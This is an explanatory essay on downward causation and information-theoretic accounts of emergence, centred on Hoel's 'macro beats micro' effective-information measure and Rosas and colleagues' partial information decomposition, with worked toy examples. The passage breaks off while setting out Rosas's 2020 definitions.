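# The "macro beats micro" account of downward causation and its coarse-graining assumptions

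## Levels, wholes and the problem of downward causation

Downward causation is the causal influence of a higher level of a system on a lower one, or of a whole on its own parts. In the standard example, a person decides to raise an arm, nerve cells fire, and the arm goes up. If the decision is a state of the brain, and the brain consists of cells, then a state of the whole seems to have changed what some of the cells did.

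Two research programmes have applied information theory to this philosophical question. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) argued that a coarser description of a system can be causally stronger than a finer one. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) argued that a whole can carry information about the future that none of its parts carries alone. Some critics suspect that the advantage of the large scale comes from how Hoel compares the levels. Others, chiefly Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024) in *Mental causation in a physical world*, object that a summary of the parts is not the whole, so it cannot represent a whole that acts on its parts.

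### States, maps and supervenience

Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* explains Hoel's idea with a group of ten neurons, each either firing (1) or silent (0). The micro state is the full list, such as 1001110110, and the macro state is the number of neurons firing, in this case six. There are 1,024 possible lists and eleven possible counts, and 210 of the lists share the count of six. "Micro" is a relative term. As *Consilience in Causation* points out, the finest scale in an analysis need not be fundamental physics, and a neuroscientist may well start from synapses.

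Counting is one kind of coarse-graining, a many-to-one map that groups micro states and treats each group as a single macro state. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2012, *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*) defines coarse-graining as a partition of the set of all micro states into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out, where each cell is a macro state. In an example from Hoel and colleagues, two binary elements have four joint states, and the map sends 00, 01 and 10 to "off" and 11 to "on". They also require the map to lose the identity of the elements it groups. This rules out putting 00 and 01 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other, because telling 01 from 10 requires knowing which element is which.

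Any macro state defined like this supervenes on the micro state, meaning that nothing can change at the higher level without a change at the lower level. In Butterfield's example, two pictures that match in every physical respect must also be equally well composed. The converse fails, since very different pictures can be equally well composed, just as 210 firing patterns give the same count. Rosas and colleagues use a statistical version, in which a feature supervenes on a system if learning the feature does not improve predictions of the future for an observer who already knows the system's complete present state. This definition covers noisy readings of the micro state as well as exact functions of it.

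Both versions relate two descriptions of the same moment, while causal questions arise only between states at different times. When six neurons fire, the count of six consists in their firing and is not caused by it.

### Change, intervention and information

A transition matrix lists the probability of each next state for each present state. In Hoel and colleagues' simplest case, two elements copy each other at every step, so 01 becomes 10, 10 becomes 01, and 00 and 11 stay the same.

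| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the elements instead turned on or off independently, each with probability 1/2, every entry would be 1/4. Under the off/on grouping, the copying pair has a two-by-two matrix in which off always leads to off and on always leads to on.

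To fill in such a table causally, one has to intervene by setting a variable to a value from outside and observing what changes as a result. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. In the copying pair, setting the first element to 1 does turn the second to 1 a step later. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(A = 1). Intervening on a macro state requires a further choice, because the system is "off" when it is in any of the states 00, 01 and 10, and the experimenter has to choose among them. Hoel and colleagues set the system to each of the three equally often and average the effects.

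Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits. If all four states of the pair are equally likely, "off" has probability 3/4 and "on" has probability 1/4, so the macro state's entropy is about 0.81 bits.

The mutual information between two variables, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If the copying pair starts in each of its four states equally often, its next state has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing the present state removes all of it, so the mutual information between the present and next states is 2 bits. For the coin-flipping pair it is zero. It is also zero for a pair that always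 moves to 00, because the next state, though perfectly predictable, does not depend on the present one.

Hoel measures causal strength by effective information, which is this same quantity calculated after setting the present state at random, with every state equally likely. In the copying pair, the macro level has less effective information than the micro level, 1 bit against 2. Hoel's claim is about other systems, in which noise or redundancy at the micro level gives the macro level the higher value.

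Mutual information by itself has no causal direction. A barometer reading carries plenty of it about tomorrow's weather without causing that weather. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Greater than the parts* that their formulas describe causes when calculated from interventions, under some further conditions, but generally describe predictive ability when calculated from passive observation. Much of the work on real brains is observational, so even where it uses the word "causal", its results should generally be read as predictive.

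### What Campbell and Sperry meant

The social scientist Donald Campbell introduced the term in *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (Campbell, 1974). His example was the jaw of a worker termite or ant, which, as Counterbalance retells it, is about as good a tool for its job as an engineer could make from the same materials. Biochemistry explains how the insect's genes direct the making of proteins and how the proteins form the jaw, but not why the insect has those genes rather than others it might have had. Explaining that requires natural selection, which works through the life and death of whole organisms, so the higher level helps determine which molecules are present at the lower one.

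Campbell did not deny causation from below. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Downward causation (or macrocausation)* describes whole and parts as each constraining the other to some degree. Heylighen (1995), in *Downward Causation*, gives the example of a society that has settled on a standard of measurement. Individuals are supposed to follow the standard, so the society as a whole shapes the measurements its members make.

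The termite example would trouble few reductionists, because its cause and effect are different objects at different times. Selection takes generations, and the survival of a termite's ancestors explains the DNA it carries now.

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry proposed a stronger form of downward causation. From studying patients and animals with surgically separated brain hemispheres, he came to think that conscious experience helps run the brain. In *Search for Beliefs to Live By Consistent with Science* (1991), he argued that mental images and insights interact with one another at their own level while also controlling the nerve cells that compose them. In a train of thought, on this view, properties of the whole network make the cells fire in certain patterns without interfering with the physics or chemistry of any cell. Sperry hoped that simple mechanical models would one day demonstrate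 the general principle, and gave the example of a rolling wheel, whose motion carries every molecule in the rim along with it. He called the irreducibility of conscious qualities an "unproven, but widely accepted, assumption".

Here the cause and the effect are in the same tissue, which makes the claim much more interesting than Campbell's and much harder to defend. If every cell still obeys the ordinary laws, the cells and those laws together seem to determine what happens next, so it is not obvious what the thought contributes.

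### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned that worry into an argument. Here M is the decision to raise an arm, P is the underlying state of the nerve cells, and N is the later movement.

1. M supervenes on P, so that the presence of P guarantees the presence of M.
2. P is a sufficient physical cause of N.
3. An event with one sufficient cause does not normally have a second, separate one. (Two assassins whose bullets arrive together are the exception, and nobody thinks that every human action works like that.)
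4. M is not just P under another name.

It follows that M does not cause N. Rejecting the fourth premise restores the decision's causal power, but only by identifying the decision with the state of the cells. Rejecting the second means that physical causes do not fully account for physical events, and the mind must supply the rest. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, present the result as a dilemma for any science of the mind: causally effective mental states appear to conflict with physical determinism, but without them consciousness becomes an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects.

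Supposing that M causes only other macro states does not obviously help. If M causes a feeling of satisfaction, for example, that feeling has its own base in the cells, and on Kim's picture M can cause the feeling only by causing that base, which P already causes. The philosopher Thomas Bontly pointed out that the argument applies wherever supervenience does, not only to minds. In that case neither decisions nor neurons cause anything, and only fundamental particles do. Some take this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong, though it does not show which one.

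The best-known replies to the exclusion argument dispute its idea of a cause. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober define causes by intervention. M contributes to N if changing M, while holding fixed anything that independently influences both, changes N. The exclusion argument seems to require changing M while P stays the same. But P guarantees M, so that test makes no sense, and failing it is no evidence against M. Christian List and Peter Menzies argue from counterfactuals. A matador's red cape enrages a bull. The cape happens to be crimson, but crimson is not the cause, because a scarlet cape would have had the same effect. Similarly, if the arm would have gone up even had slightly different cells realized the decision, then the decision made the difference, not the exact state of the cells. Butterfield endorses both replies. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives a related example of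 a thermostat. The positions of all the particles in a room could in theory predict its reading, but would still give a poor understanding of what causes what.

If causes are whatever makes a difference, these replies show that the decision is a cause of the arm's rising. But Kim's second premise is about what *suffices* for an effect. Someone who thinks that real causes must produce their effects can agree that the decision is the right thing to cite and still ask what it adds. The bull example does not show that any cell did something other than what the earlier micro state and the laws had already fixed.

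Hoel's response unusually accepts the exclusion principle. Hoel and colleagues agree that causation occurs at only one level, since otherwise causes would be counted twice, and then measure which level is stronger. Where the macro level is stronger, they conclude that the micro level should be excluded. Rosas and colleagues separate supervenience, which holds at an instant, from causal power, which shows up over time, whereas Kim's argument puts the two side by side. They see no contradiction in a feature that the parts fully determine now and that still predicts something about the future that no single part can predict.

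### Three claims that share a name

People who defend "macro causation" may mean that macro states cause later macro states, that macro states cause changes in micro states, or that a whole causes changes in its own parts. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Macro-to-macro causation is the most modest kind. The number of neurons firing in one group may reliably determine the number firing in the next, while which neurons fire remains close to random. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that some scholars consider such causation as real as causation among the parts, while others distrust even this kind because it depends on the choice of coarse-graining. Hoel's 2013 paper addresses this kind of causation. It measures how strongly micro states affect micro states and how strongly macro states affect macro states, then compares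 the two numbers. It does not measure any effect of the macro on the micro. The physicist Sara Walker noted in a preface to the paper's reprint in Levin and Adams (2016), *Mathematics and modeling*, that it remained an open question whether the macro could intervene on the micro, "and not just beat it".

Two toy systems from Rosas and colleagues show that macro-to-macro and macro-to-micro effects can occur separately. Both use a row of binary elements and its parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. In the first system, parity tends to persist from step to step while everything else is random. Current parity therefore predicts future parity, but even the complete current state does not help predict what any individual element will do. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling. In the second system, the parity of the whole row determines the next state of one particular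 element, and the other elements are random. This meets their definition of downward causation, in which a supervenient feature predicts something about the future of a specific part that no single part predicts.

The definition is clear and testable, but it uses "downward" in a limited sense. An engineer could build the second system by wiring every element into an ordinary logic gate. The parity predicts the chosen element better than any single part does, but the complete micro state also predicts it perfectly well, and the definition of supervenience guarantees that no macro feature can predict it better than that state.

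Whole-to-parts causation, the kind Sperry had in mind, is more demanding. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call it self-causation and require that cause and effect share the same physical entity. A brain altering its own neurons would qualify, but the motor cortex moving a muscle does not, because the cortex is controlling a separate thing. They also exclude parity, because it is a quantity computed from the elements and not a thing made of them. They concede that examples are scarce, noting that David Chalmers found this sort of causation reasonable in theory but knew of no actual case.

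Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) maintain that Kim's argument does not rule out whole-to-parts causation, because Kim's macro state is not a level containing several macro entities. That inference seems hasty, because if the micro state suffices for what happens next, it suffices however the higher level is organized. Their stronger point is that physical theories describe how states evolve but not which states are causes, so physical determination alone does not exclude any cause. Whether Kim's argument rules out whole-to-parts causation depends far more on this distinction between determination and causation than on the number of entities at the higher level.

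The joint label for the two information-theoretic programmes comes from this dispute. Hoel's title announced that macro can beat micro. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi used the phrase "macro beats micro" for the models of both Hoel and Rosas, and contrasted it with their own "whole beats its parts". The grouping has a basis, since both programmes define the macro state as a function of the micro state. But the label fits Rosas's group poorly, because their macro features beat only parts taken singly or in small groups, whereas Hoel compares an entire macro level with an entire micro level and reports that the macro can win.

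## Hoel's case that a coarser description can be causally stronger

Hoel argues that a macro description can be causally stronger than the micro description beneath it, even though anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state and knows much more besides. In his account, causal strength depends on how detailed the description is, how reliably each state produces its effect, and how far different states produce different effects. Grouping states loses detail but can improve the other two.

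### Determinism, degeneracy and size

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between C, a present state set at random from n equally likely ones, and E, the state that follows:

EI = I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C).

Each entropy on the right has a maximum of log₂ n bits. Dividing by that maximum gives two scores between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

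Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor, and 0 if every state can lead to any of the n states with equal probability. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if all n states come up equally often as successors. It follows that

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Hoel (2016) calls the difference in brackets "effectiveness" in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2013 paper. The copying pair scores 1 for determinism and 0 for degeneracy. The coin-flipping pair scores 0 on both, and the pair that always moves to 00 scores 1 on both, so neither has any EI.

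The two scores are related to sufficiency and necessity. High determinism means that a cause is enough to bring about its effect, and low degeneracy means that few other causes would have produced the same effect. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel illustrates necessity with a system that stays in state 6 once it gets there. Setting the system to state 5 also leads to state 6, so the system did not need to be in state 6 already. Someone who only watched it sitting in state 6 might miss this and conclude that state 6 is the sole cause of state 6.

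The last factor, log₂ n, makes EI increase with the number of states. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel 2016; journal version 2017) defends this factor by comparing a light switch with a dial. The switch has two positions and its bulb has two states. The dial has 256 settings, each giving a different brightness. Both are perfectly effective, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has an EI of 8 bits, which fits the intuition that the dial gives its user more control.

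Grouping states can only reduce their number, n, so size always favours the micro level. A macro level therefore has more effective information only if grouping raises effectiveness by a larger factor than it lowers log₂ n.

### A system with four states

Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 each move to 1, 2 or 3 with probability one third, while state 4 always stays at 4. If an experimenter sets all four states equally often, all four are also equally common as successors, so H(E) is 2 bits. Starting in state 4 leaves no uncertainty about the successor, while starting in any other state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The average uncertainty, H(E|C), is therefore ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, and the EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. Determinism is 0.406 and degeneracy is zero.

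Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 together and leaving state 4 by itself gives two macro states. The system never crosses from one group to the other, so each macro state has exactly one successor, itself. Determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the macro EI is 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits higher than the micro EI.

Hoel and colleagues divide such a gain into two parts. The change in effectiveness, multiplied by the macro level's size, is (1 − 0.406) × 1 = 0.594 bits. The change in size, multiplied by the micro level's effectiveness, is 0.406 × (1 − 2) = −0.406 bits. Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to the same 0.189 bits.

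Four states allow fifteen groupings, counting the one that leaves every state separate, and most of them make things worse.

| Grouping | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4), the micro level | 0.406 | 0 | 0.811 |
| (1,2)(3)(4) | 0.614 | 0.034 | 0.918 |
| (1,2,3)(4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,2)(3,4) | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |

The last grouping does badly because it combines state 3, whose next state varies, with state 4, whose next state is fixed. A macro level has to group states that behave alike, and an arbitrary grouping usually destroys causal structure.

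The next state depends only on whether the present state is state 4. Equal micro interventions set the system to state 4 in one trial out of four, so learning whether it is in state 4 gives 0.811 bits of information. Equal macro interventions set it to state 4 half the time, which raises this to 1 bit. Hoel regards this difference as part of what it means to intervene at a level, but Aaronson (2017), in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the macro probabilities should come from adding up the micro ones.

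### The 2013 procedure

The 2013 paper turned this comparison into a general search. Hoel and colleagues begin with a micro mechanism, such as a set of logic gates and their wiring, and never alter it afterwards. They set the system to every micro state in order to fill in the micro transition matrix, and they calculate its EI. Then they choose a grouping, subject to some rules about what may go together, and derive the macro matrix from the micro one. For each macro state they average the effects of its micro states, then add up the probabilities of the next micro states inside each group. They calculate EI again with all macro states equally likely, repeat the exercise for every permitted grouping, and keep the highest value. Causal emergence is then

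CE = EI(macro) − EI(micro).

If no grouping gives a positive result, Hoel and his coauthors call this causal reduction, and the micro level is the one to use. They never add a law or force that operates only at the macro level.

One of their systems contains no noise. It has six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. The gates form a ring of three pairs, and both gates in each pair take their inputs from the two gates of the previous pair. Every state has exactly one successor, so determinism is 1. But the states 00, 01 and 10 in one pair all produce 00 in the next, so degeneracy is about 0.6. When all 64 micro states are equally likely, each pair turns on in only a quarter of the trials and contributes 0.811 bits, the same figure as in the four-state system. The three pairs together have an EI of 2.43 bits out of a possible 6.

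If each pair of gates counts as one element that is "on" only when both gates are on, the ring becomes three elements that each copy the one before. The eight macro states all have different successors, so the macro level reaches 3 bits, 0.57 more than the micro level. This case is important for Hoel because it shows that causal emergence does not require randomness, and that it is enough for several micro states to have the same successor.

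The thesis reports the following values for this and other systems:

| System | Micro EI | Macro EI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AND gates without noise | 2.43 | 3.00 | +0.57 |
| Four AND gates with noise | 1.15 | 1.55 | +0.40 |
| Two elements that respond to bursts | 1.38 | 2.00 | +0.62 |
| Nine neuron-like elements | 0.59 | 3.51 | +2.92 |
| A circuit of nine gates that computes XOR | 7.43 | 2.00 | −5.43 |

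With the noisy gates, the macro level is more effective mainly because it is more predictable. Determinism rises from 0.34 to 0.78, and Hoel attributes 91% of the gain in effectiveness to this rise and the rest to lower degeneracy. The burst system is grouped over time. Each element produces two spikes only after receiving two in a row, so analyzing one time step misses most of what happens and gives only 0.16 bits. Analyzing two steps gives 1.38 bits, and treating each pair of steps as a single macro step gives 2 bits.

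The neuron-like system is the closest of these examples to biology. Its nine elements form three groups. The elements fire spontaneously at slightly different rates, and a group responds strongly only when all the elements of another group fire together for two time steps. The micro description has an effectiveness of only 0.033. When Hoel and colleagues instead describe each group as inhibited, receptive or bursting, effectiveness rises to 0.74. Since the elements within a group have different firing rates, the example also shows that grouping can raise effectiveness even when micro states are not interchangeable.

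In the XOR circuit, by contrast, the macro description has lower EI than the micro one. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and engineers can build one out of simpler gates. These simpler gates are already deterministic and mostly have distinct effects, so a macro description that leaves them out has little to improve and loses more than five bits of EI. The result shows that EI does not automatically favour large scales, a bias that would make it worthless as a measure.

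These toy systems show that causal emergence is possible under this measure, but not how common it is. A system the size of a brain has far too many possible groupings to test them all, though some can be ruled out without testing. A macro level with m states can never have an EI above log₂ m, so it cannot beat a micro level whose EI is already higher than that. If the micro level has an effectiveness of 1, no macro level can have a higher EI. Hoel and colleagues conjecture that nervous systems probably have plenty of the noise and degeneracy that grouping can remove, because evolution has to cope with unpredictability and tends to produce several ways of doing the same job.

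### Coarse descriptions as codes

The 2013 paper showed that the numbers could come out in the macro level's favour, but gave little idea of why a summary should ever have more of anything than the thing it summarizes. Hoel found an explanation in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A channel, such as a telephone line, turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities. Those probabilities are fixed, but the amount of information that gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined the channel's capacity as the most that any choice of input frequencies can achieve:

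C = max over p(X) of I(X;Y).

A transition matrix has the same form as a channel, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs, so the four-state system can carry messages. Suppose each state stands for two binary digits, with state 1 for 00, state 2 for 01 and so on. A twelve-digit message then takes six steps. But when the sender uses state 1, 2 or 3, the receiver sees one of those three at random, which is the right one only a third of the time. If all four symbols are equally common, half of them arrive wrong.

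Alternatively, states 1, 2 and 3 can all stand for 0 and state 4 for 1. Each step now carries one digit, so the same message takes twelve steps, but it arrives without error. One bit per step is also the capacity of this channel, so no other code could do better. Hoel concludes that a macro level is a kind of code, and that the best macro level makes full use of a system's *causal capacity*, the highest EI that any permitted choice of model can reach. Hoel's *Now published* uses the same idea to define emergence as the error correction that a macro scale adds to the relations between causes and effects.

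The comparison with coding is a good one, and it shows why the result isn't paradoxical. Grouping states leaves the moves among states 1, 2 and 3 as random as before, just as a code leaves the telephone line unchanged. In the macro description, those states count as one cause because the noise erases the difference between them at the next step. But the capacity is a property of the micro transition matrix, so a sender who thinks only in terms of micro states could also reach it, by using state 4 half the time. The macro model leads the experimenter to the best pattern of interventions without adding anything to what the system can do.

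The analogy also shows when causal emergence cannot happen. In a symmetric channel, every input has the same pattern of noise and no output is favoured overall. Information theorists have proved that such a channel reaches its capacity when all inputs are used equally often. Hoel's micro interventions use them equally often, so a system with a symmetric micro matrix already reaches its capacity at the micro level, and no grouping can raise its EI.

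Hoel allows modellers to do more than group states. In a system of eight states, six lead at random to any of the eight, and the other two each lead back to themselves. The system's EI is 0.63 bits, but a model that includes only the last two states has an EI of 1 bit, which Hoel also counts as causal emergence. A modeller may also hold some elements fixed or hide others inside a "black box". As the modeller gets more options, the best available EI approaches the channel capacity. Calling all of these models "macro" stretches the word, because the two-state model is no coarser than the original and only leaves out the states that lead to random outcomes.

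Varley and Hoel (2022) later addressed the suspicion that the macro level was getting information from nowhere. In *Emergence as the conversion of information*, they accept that it cannot. They measured the mutual information between the past and future of small logic networks, using the probabilities produced by each network's own long-run behaviour rather than resetting them at each level. In that setting, coarse-graining never increases the total information, but it can change the type. In some networks the total stayed exactly the same while redundant information, which several elements each carry separately, was replaced by synergistic information, which they carry only jointly. Varley and Hoel describe the 2013 result similarly, as a conversion of uncertainty about transitions into causally useful information. In the four-state system, the next micro state has 2 bits of entropy, of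 which only 0.811 depend on the present state. The next macro state has 1 bit of entropy, all of which depends on the present state.

### From one winning scale to many

Hoel came to think that the original theory had "holes and flaws". The two main ones were that it relied on one particular measure and that it picked a single best scale, although people usefully describe a computer at several scales, such as circuitry, machine code and the operating system. Hoel set out a revised version, Causal Emergence 2.0, in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, published in January 2026.

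The revised theory starts from sufficiency and necessity, which Hoel calls "causal primitives" because a survey of causal measures, *Consilience in Causation*, had found some form of them in every measure it covered. For a cause c and an effect e,

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause instead of c).

In the four-state system, the step from state 4 to state 4 has a sufficiency and a necessity of 1. The step from state 1 to state 2 has a sufficiency of 1/3. Its necessity is 7/9, because the system still reaches state 2 with probability 2/9 if it starts in one of the other three states, chosen at random.

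To score a whole scale, Hoel goes back to determinism and degeneracy, and reverses the second so that higher numbers are better. With specificity = 1 − degeneracy, the score for the causal primitives is

CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

This equals determinism minus degeneracy, so the new score is the old effectiveness renamed. The innovation is in leaving out log₂ n and in how Hoel then uses the scores.

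Instead of jumping to the best macro level, Hoel follows a path of increasingly coarse groupings and credits each step with the amount by which it raises CP. The path ends at the grouping with the highest CP, or, if several tie, at the one that keeps the most states. For the four-state system, one such path is

(1)(2)(3)(4) → (1,2)(3)(4) → (1,2,3)(4).

CP rises from 0.406 to 0.579 and then to 1. The first step adds 0.174 and the second adds 0.421, so the system's causal emergence is now their sum, 0.594.

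Hoel also measures how evenly the gains spread along the path. If pᵢ is step i's share of the total gain, then

emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Emergent complexity is zero if one step accounts for the whole gain and highest if all steps contribute equally. In the four-state example it is about 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that each divide naturally into two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group behave identically, most of the gain comes at the last step, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, so intermediate groupings account for more of the gain and emergent complexity rises to 2.56 bits.

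A single path leaves out most of the possible scales, and the choice of path is partly arbitrary. In the four-state system, the path could just as well have begun by joining states 2 and 3. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, remove this limitation by considering every possible grouping, of which there are already 4,140 for a system with eight states. They arrange the groupings in a lattice, with the finest at the bottom and the coarsest at the top, and compare each scale with all the finer scales that could produce it through further merging. They credit a scale only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among those finer scales. They call the scales with positive credit the emergent hierarchy.

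Usually very few scales qualify. In one six-state system, the micro level has a CP of 0.63. One way of grouping the states into three macro states lowers the CP to 0.13, while another, which joins them in suitable pairs, raises it to 0.84. In a five-state system, only five of the 52 possible scales receive any credit. The most credit goes to the grouping a person would probably choose from the diagram, which separates the state where the system starts, the two states it cycles between, and the two where it can end up.

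The credits given to different scales can add up to more than 1, the maximum CP for any scale. In the four-state system, the micro level gets 0.406, the full grouping (1,2,3)(4) gets 0.421, and the three ways of joining two of the wandering states get 0.174 each, for a total of about 1.35. This happens because those three equivalent groupings each receive credit for removing the same noise. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the credits need not add up to 1, and suggest methods from game theory that might fix this. Until then, the credits are useful for identifying which scales contribute, but much less so for saying that a given scale accounts for 40% of a system's causation.

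The lattice reveals patterns that picking a single best scale would hide. Some systems are "top-heavy", with most of the causal contribution near the coarsest scales, and others are "bottom-heavy". Jansma and Hoel grew networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. One parameter set how strongly new links were biased toward nodes that already had many. A weak bias produced bottom-heavy systems, and a strong bias produced top-heavy ones. Emergent complexity peaked close to the value that produces "scale-free" networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. There are too many ways to group 40 states to check them all, so these results rely on a sampling method that follows the most promising merges.

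Jansma and Hoel also used cycles to design systems in which exactly one macro scale receives credit. Suppose a system stays in its present state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in the cycle with probability 0.8. Joining two neighbouring states makes the system less predictable, because it stays in the joint state with probability 0.6 and leaves with probability 0.4. Joining the whole cycle removes all uncertainty, because the system never leaves the cycle. In one set of examples with 877 possible scales, a single macro scale received all the credit above the micro level.

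### What the revision changed

Dropping the size factor makes the biggest difference. Suppose a system has eight states in two classes of four, and each state moves to each member of its own class with probability 1/4. The EI is 1 bit both at the micro level and when each class becomes a macro state, so there is no causal emergence by the 2013 standard. But CP rises from 1/3 to 1. *Quantifying emergent complexity* uses a system of this type to argue that the original theory missed real cases of macro causation.

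The two versions of the theory can also contradict each other. Suppose each of the eight states now stays where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other three in its class. The micro level has an EI of about 2.37 bits and the macro level still has 1 bit, so the micro level is causally stronger under the 2013 theory. But the micro level's CP is 0.79 and the macro level's is 1, so under the revised theory there is causal emergence of 0.21.

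Whether this is progress depends on what "stronger" should mean. In 2016 Hoel used the switch and the dial to argue that size matters to causation, but the new score ignores size and rates them equal. A macro level can now score well for being reliable even when it discards most of the control that the micro level offers. Hoel drops size on the grounds that it prevents a fair comparison across scales, and says that anyone looking for one best model can put it back. That is reasonable advice for a modeller, but it suggests that there are at least two things to measure, and that macro levels have an advantage in reliability far more often than in total control.

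Other changes do more to accommodate critics. The revised papers still recommend setting all states equally often at each scale, but they report that gains in CP can persist under other choices. *Consilience in Causation* had meanwhile found EI to be the most conservative of the measures it compared. Jansma and Hoel also stopped requiring a macro scale to reproduce the micro dynamics faithfully, a condition that the 2026 paper keeps. They say checking for it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data.

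Hoel's philosophical claim has also become weaker. Under the 2013 exclusion rule, a coarser description that was better by only a fraction of a bit could leave the parts with no causal role, an implication Hoel now finds counterintuitive. In the new theory, the micro level keeps its own causal contribution and higher scales add to it. This is more plausible, but it is no longer a direct answer to Kim's exclusion argument, because it simply assumes that several scales can contribute causally.

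In both versions, no macro level can add anything if every micro state has exactly one successor and no two states share one. The basic equations of classical mechanics describe a world much like that. Hoel replies that physics is unfinished, and that scientists almost always study open systems, which outside events disturb. Only a model of the entire universe would have no outside, and Hoel follows Pearl in holding that talk of causes would lose its meaning in such a model, because nobody could intervene from outside.

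This is a good reply for working science. A biologist's model of a cell will always contain noise, and it helps to know which scale handles the noise best. But Hoel wants more than useful models. Hoel told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence "is a way of claiming that your agent description is really real". If the noise in a brain comes only from particles that the model leaves out, the macro level has beaten only an incomplete micro description. A reductionist can accept every number in Hoel's papers and still hold that a complete micro description would leave the agent with nothing to add.

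## Rosas's case that a whole can inform the future beyond its parts

Because the micro state fixes the macro state, the macro state cannot be the better predictor. Write X for the complete present state, V for a macro feature computed from it, and X′ and V′ for their later values. The data processing inequality guarantees that the mutual information I(V;V′) is never greater than I(X;X′). Hoel gets a macro advantage by resetting each level so that all its states are equally common. Rosas and colleagues keep the frequencies that the system itself produces, but compare the macro feature with single parts instead of the complete state. They ask whether it predicts anything about the future that no single part predicts.

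### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Answering that question requires separating information that a single part holds from information that several parts hold only together. In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a method for this called partial information decomposition (PID), which divides the information that several sources give about a target according to which sources give it.

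Mediano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant information, because either eye can see it alone. Depth from stereo vision is synergistic, because it requires both eyes. Unique information comes from only one source, such as the sight of something so far to the left that the nose hides it from the right eye.

For two sources A and B and a target Y, the amounts must satisfy

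I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Somebody has to supply a fourth, usually by defining redundancy, and there are many rival definitions.

For an XOR gate, the choice makes no difference. If the inputs are independent fair bits, neither alone gives any information about the output, but together they give 1 bit. As long as no component of this information can be negative, the whole bit must be synergy.

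The synergy of an AND gate depends on how redundancy is defined. The two inputs together give 0.811 bits about the output, and each gives 0.311 bits alone. If independent inputs share nothing, the redundancy is zero and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.623 = 0.189 bits. A popular alternative, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy equal to the smallest amount that any input gives alone, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

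The gap between equations and unknowns widens quickly as sources are added. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that yields 18 unknown terms and 7 equations for three sources, and 166 terms and 15 equations for four. Rosas and his coauthors therefore combine the terms. Their synergy of order k is the information that the whole system gives about the target and that no group of k or fewer parts gives by itself. With k = 1, this excludes information that any single part gives, and with k = 2 it also excludes information that any pair gives.

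Rosas's argument also requires dividing up the future. An extension called integrated information decomposition splits both the sources and the target into parts, which produces 16 terms for a two-part system. It separates what A and B jointly predict about A's next state from what they jointly predict about a joint property of the next state, such as whether A and B will match.

### The 2020 definitions

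The theory applies to supervenient features, meaning those that add no predictive information once the complete present state is known. A frequency spectrum is generally not supervenient, because calculating it requires the system's states at many moments.

A supervenient feature V shows causal emergence of order k if

Un⁽ᵏ⁾(V; X′ | X) > 0,

where Un⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the information V gives about the system's later state that no group of k or fewer parts gives on its own. It follows that a system needs at least two parts to have an emergent feature, and that a feature computed from one part alone never qualifies.

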